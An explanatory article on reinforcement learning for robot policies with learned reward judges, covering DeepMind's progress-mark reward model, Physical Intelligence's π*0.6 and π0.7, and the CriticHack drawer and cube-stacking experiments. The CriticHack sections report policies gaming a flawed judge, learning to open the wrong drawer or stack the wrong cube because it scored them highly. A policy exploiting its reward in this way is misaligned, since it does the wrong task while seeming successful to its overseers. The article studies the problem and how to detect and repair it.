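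Amin and colleagues compared one method of each kind on the same laundry-folding data from real robots. Score conditioning completed by far the most tasks per hour. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. The reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was stable only with very small updates and struggled to improve on the starting policy. PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, but here it had to use recordings of older policies, so this result doesn't show how well reinforcement learning works in general.

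### Learning from marks of progress

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used reinforcement learning to improve its imitation-trained agent in the simulated Playhouse. The judge had to learn from people's opinions, but two five-minute sessions with different rooms and requests are hard to compare. So in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team had annotators compare moments within one recording. Annotators clicked wherever the agent made progress towards its instruction or moved further from it.

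If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, annotators gave positive marks for picking up the duck and for entering the bedroom. They gave negative marks for picking up something else or knocking over other objects, so the marks could reflect requirements that the instruction left out. They also gave a positive mark for a relevant question, such as "The white or the red one?" Annotators made 5,104,000 marks in 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

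The reward model estimates a utility $U(x_t)$, where $x_t$ stands for all the images and dialogue up to time $t$. A positive mark between an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later moment $t_2$ counts as a preference for the later one. As in the ranking of robot policies, the Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in utility into a probability:

$$P(t_2 \text{ preferred to } t_1) = \sigma\big(U(x_{t_2}) - U(x_{t_1})\big)$$

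The loss for a pair of moments depends on the marks between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{t_2}) - U(x_{t_1})\big) & \text{only positive marks} \\ -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{t_1}) - U(x_{t_2})\big) & \text{only negative marks} \\ C\,\big(U(x_{t_2}) - U(x_{t_1})\big)^2 & \text{no marks} \end{cases}$$

The loss is 0.13 if the utility rises by 2 across a positive mark and 2.13 if it falls by 2. The last line, weighted by a constant $C$, keeps the utility steady when nothing notable happens. The team ignored pairs with both kinds of mark between them. It also created extra examples of failure in about a third of the episodes by swapping in an instruction or reply from another recording.

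During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to $U(x_T) - U(x_0)$. An agent gains reward by picking up a cup and loses that reward by dropping the cup, so it can't build up a high total by repeatedly doing both.

The team also kept the behaviour-cloning loss, so each update trained the agent both on practice attempts scored by the reward model and on imitating recordings of people. Continued imitation probably helps by keeping the agent's behaviour similar to what annotators have seen, because the reward model gives useful scores only for such behaviour.

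When people gave the finished agent instructions live and judged the results, it succeeded 89% of the time. This was 93% of the rate for people in the same role, although the paper gives 92% in places. The agent also completed tasks sooner than the version trained only by imitation. On recorded scenarios, it did better than an imitation-trained agent with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

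For comparison, the team trained agents on exact, programmed rewards for six kinds of task, such as lifting and counting. These agents did well on tests of those tasks but poorly on a harder version of the Standardised Test Suite, which has 162 scenarios taken from people's sessions with agents. The team presumes the agents couldn't handle the variety of people's requests. It was therefore more useful to have an approximate reward that covered the whole range of requests than an exact one that covered only a few kinds.

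The cycle can also repeat. For requests to build a tower, the team collected 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model and an agent, then collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent and trained again. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people on the tower scenarios. But each round needed new marks, because the agent's behaviour had changed.

Training on annotators' marks of progress may also make an agent short-sighted. For example, an agent told to fill a shelf might have to take a cup off it to make room for something larger. Annotators may mark this as a step backwards, and the agent could then learn to avoid it.

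In the live evaluation, people judged each interaction only as a success or a failure. Readers can't tell from an 89% success rate how the other 11% of interactions failed, or whether some kinds of failure had become more common during training.

### Success and wrong-object failures can rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, counted different kinds of failure separately. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The simulator measured both distances, so the counts didn't depend on a judge.

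The starting policy, trained by imitation, succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. They tested every policy from the same 512 starting points.

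| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success rose with all four kinds of training, but the policies trained with a learned judge as the reward also opened the wrong drawer much more often. The control's wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Only the reward differed, so the judges must have caused the extra wrong-object failures. Training against Robometer from a second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8.

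Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real robot arm, without further training and with 120 trials for each condition:

| Policy | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the true opening | 20.0 | 10.0 |

After training on Robometer, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. Its wrong-object rate was 14.2 points higher than with the control reward (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but this could be due to chance.

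### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common test of a judge is how often it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would achieve 50%. Robometer achieved 85.0% on the starting policy's rollouts, which seems good enough to train with.

This figure hides a large difference between two kinds of failure. The starting policy failed 424 times, but only 72 of these were wrong-object failures. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, so they were easy to recognise. Robometer scored successes above these failures 91.4% of the time, but above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

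$$\frac{352}{424}\times 91.4\% + \frac{72}{424}\times 53.9\% \approx 85.0\%$$

Robometer seems to recognise the kind of task but not the object. Rescoring recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup" brought the average scores below 0.02. But when the instruction named the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. RoboReward made the same mistake. Many policies also ignore which object an instruction names, and training against a judge with this weakness can't correct that.

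### Which behaviour becomes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises large changes to the policy. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces rollout $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the judge's score. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

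The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy differs from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this definition into the objective shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

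$Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The formula multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor that grows with its score. Take starting shares close to those in the drawer task, with made-up scores and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
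| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Wrong-object failures become more common even though the judge scores successes higher. With a large $\beta$, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the overall average, which is 0.38 here. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above that, so both become more common, while low-scoring failures become less common.

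A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy change more, and then the ranking of the top two outcomes matters. The next table gives the shares of success and wrong-object failures, first with the scores above and then with those two scores swapped:

| $\beta$ | Success scores 0.80, wrong object 0.75 | Success scores 0.75, wrong object 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% and 25% | 31% and 28% |
| 0.1 | 66% and 33% | 42% and 57% |
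| 0.02 | 94% and 6% | 9% and 91% |

If the judge is slightly biased toward the wrong object, the policy's success rate rises at first and then collapses. Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a simpler experiment, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

Filtering carries a similar risk, except that the judge's approval rate for each kind of rollout replaces the exponential factor. Robometer's published recipe counts a rollout as successful once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On 4,464 drawer rollouts from the simpler experiments, this test accepted 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. Filtering with this test would have kept about 2,500 rollouts, about 40% of which showed the robot opening the wrong drawer.

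The formula is only approximate for full training because it can't account for behaviour that the starting policy never produces. For the main Robometer experiment, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases across eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

### Predicting the problem before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave another cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the robot had taken the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

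The researchers therefore predicted more wrong-object stacks when the other cube stood in the second position and was nearly the same red. Training raised the rate of these stacks from 20% to 69%. The researchers predicted no increase when the two cubes swapped places, or when the policy trained with both a nearly red cube and a blue one. In both cases wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to more than 80%.

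This suggests checking the judge before training by running the starting policy, labeling each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the judge's average scores for each group. The check takes 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could label them by watching videos. Its predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main experiments, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

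Applying the check to a new task takes some judgement, because the right comparison depends on which outcomes the policy can choose between. In the drawer task, the researchers compared wrong-object failures with all rollouts. In the stacking task, they compared them only with successes, because the policy was choosing between two positions. After the cubes changed places, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all rollouts averaged 0.34. Comparing against all rollouts, as in the drawer task, would therefore have predicted more wrong-object stacks, but they disappeared.

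### Hiding the wrong object's movement

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without labels. A wrong-object failure earns a high score because the judge sees something move as if the robot were doing the task. Their method removes that movement from the images:

1. The simulator stores the positions of everything in the scene during the rollout.
2. After the rollout, a program restores the eight moments that the judge will score, but puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started.
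3. The simulator renders these moments again, and Robometer scores the new images with the original instruction.

If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, so the robot seems to have achieved nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes stayed at about 0.6. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true opening. On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

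Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the policy worse; after training on it, the policy succeeded only 25 times in 512. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far.

Re-rendering requires a simulator, because a real kitchen can't be returned to an earlier moment with only one drawer changed. It also requires a clear list of the objects the instruction names, which some instructions don't provide. "The cup" is ambiguous when there are two cups, and "clear the table" doesn't name the objects that have to move. The method can hide damage too. If the robot knocks over the red cup while moving the blue one, the new images show the red cup upright, so the judge can't penalize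 the accident. The method doesn't help with other mistakes, such as putting the right cup too far from the plate.

The researchers also trained a small, simple classifier to judge a single task, using 384 drawer rollouts labelled by the simulator. Some of these rollouts came from policies that had earlier trained against a learned judge. As the only reward for the second starting policy, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score worked no better. The classifier worked better here than a general judge, but it needs new labels for each task.

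### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The largest published gains on real robots come from methods in which people decide whether each attempt succeeded. Amin and colleagues used such a method to train π∗0.6, a policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The learned component of their method is a *value function*, which predicts how many steps remain until success from the camera images and the instruction. It learns to do this from people's verdicts on earlier attempts.

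Changes in this prediction show which actions helped. Suppose that before the robot reaches for a cup, the value function predicts 200 more steps. Fifty steps later the robot holds the cup, and the prediction is 120. The robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate, so the *advantage* of its actions is +30. If it fumbles the cup and the prediction is 180 instead, the advantage is −30. The policy trains on all the attempts, with the words "Advantage: positive" as an extra input if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot is deployed, the policy receives the positive label.

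After this training, the success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The method could also remove a specific fault. When shirts were laid out in a certain way, the earlier policy often folded them with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, starting from that layout, brought success to 97%. But the number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round of training and doubled only after the second.

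In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) leave the large policy unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements. The small network receives a compressed summary of the large policy's internal representation, along with the movement the policy proposes. Training penalises large departures from that proposal. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure. Within a few hours of practice, success at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. Each task had one fixed instruction, so the summary omits the language.

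π0.7, from April 2026, brings these skills into one general policy, and in October it was still the newest named model on the website of its developer, Physical Intelligence. Ai and colleagues trained it partly on attempts that π∗0.6 had made during reinforcement learning, adding a label for speed to those for quality and mistakes. When the robot runs, the prompt asks for a speed that only about 15% of the recordings for that task matched. π0.7 had about the same success rate as the separate π∗0.6 policies for laundry, espresso and boxes, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster. A version without the labels did worse on all of these tasks, so the extra recordings were not enough on their own.

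π0.7 was also much better than earlier models at following requests that contradicted its training data, such as putting rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin. But it was also trained on more varied data and with goal images, so the improvement may have little to do with the quality labels.

These results show that practice can make a policy much better than imitation alone does when the verdicts are reliable. They are weaker evidence about training against a judge such as Robometer, because people supplied the verdicts. In most of the tasks, the robot also had little opportunity to perform the right action on the wrong object, and the papers don't report such failures separately.

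*CriticHack* covers two tasks and small policies that started with low success rates. The reweighting formula suggests that the low starting rates matter. Suppose a policy already succeeds 90% of the time, with 5% wrong-object failures and 5% other failures. With the same scores as before and $\beta = 0.5$, success rises to 94% and wrong-object failures stay at about 5%, because there are few low-scoring failures for them to replace. The same judge could therefore harm a policy that has just begun to learn but be fairly harmless for one that has nearly mastered its task. Unfortunately, a general judge would save the most work on a new task, because nobody has labelled any attempts yet.
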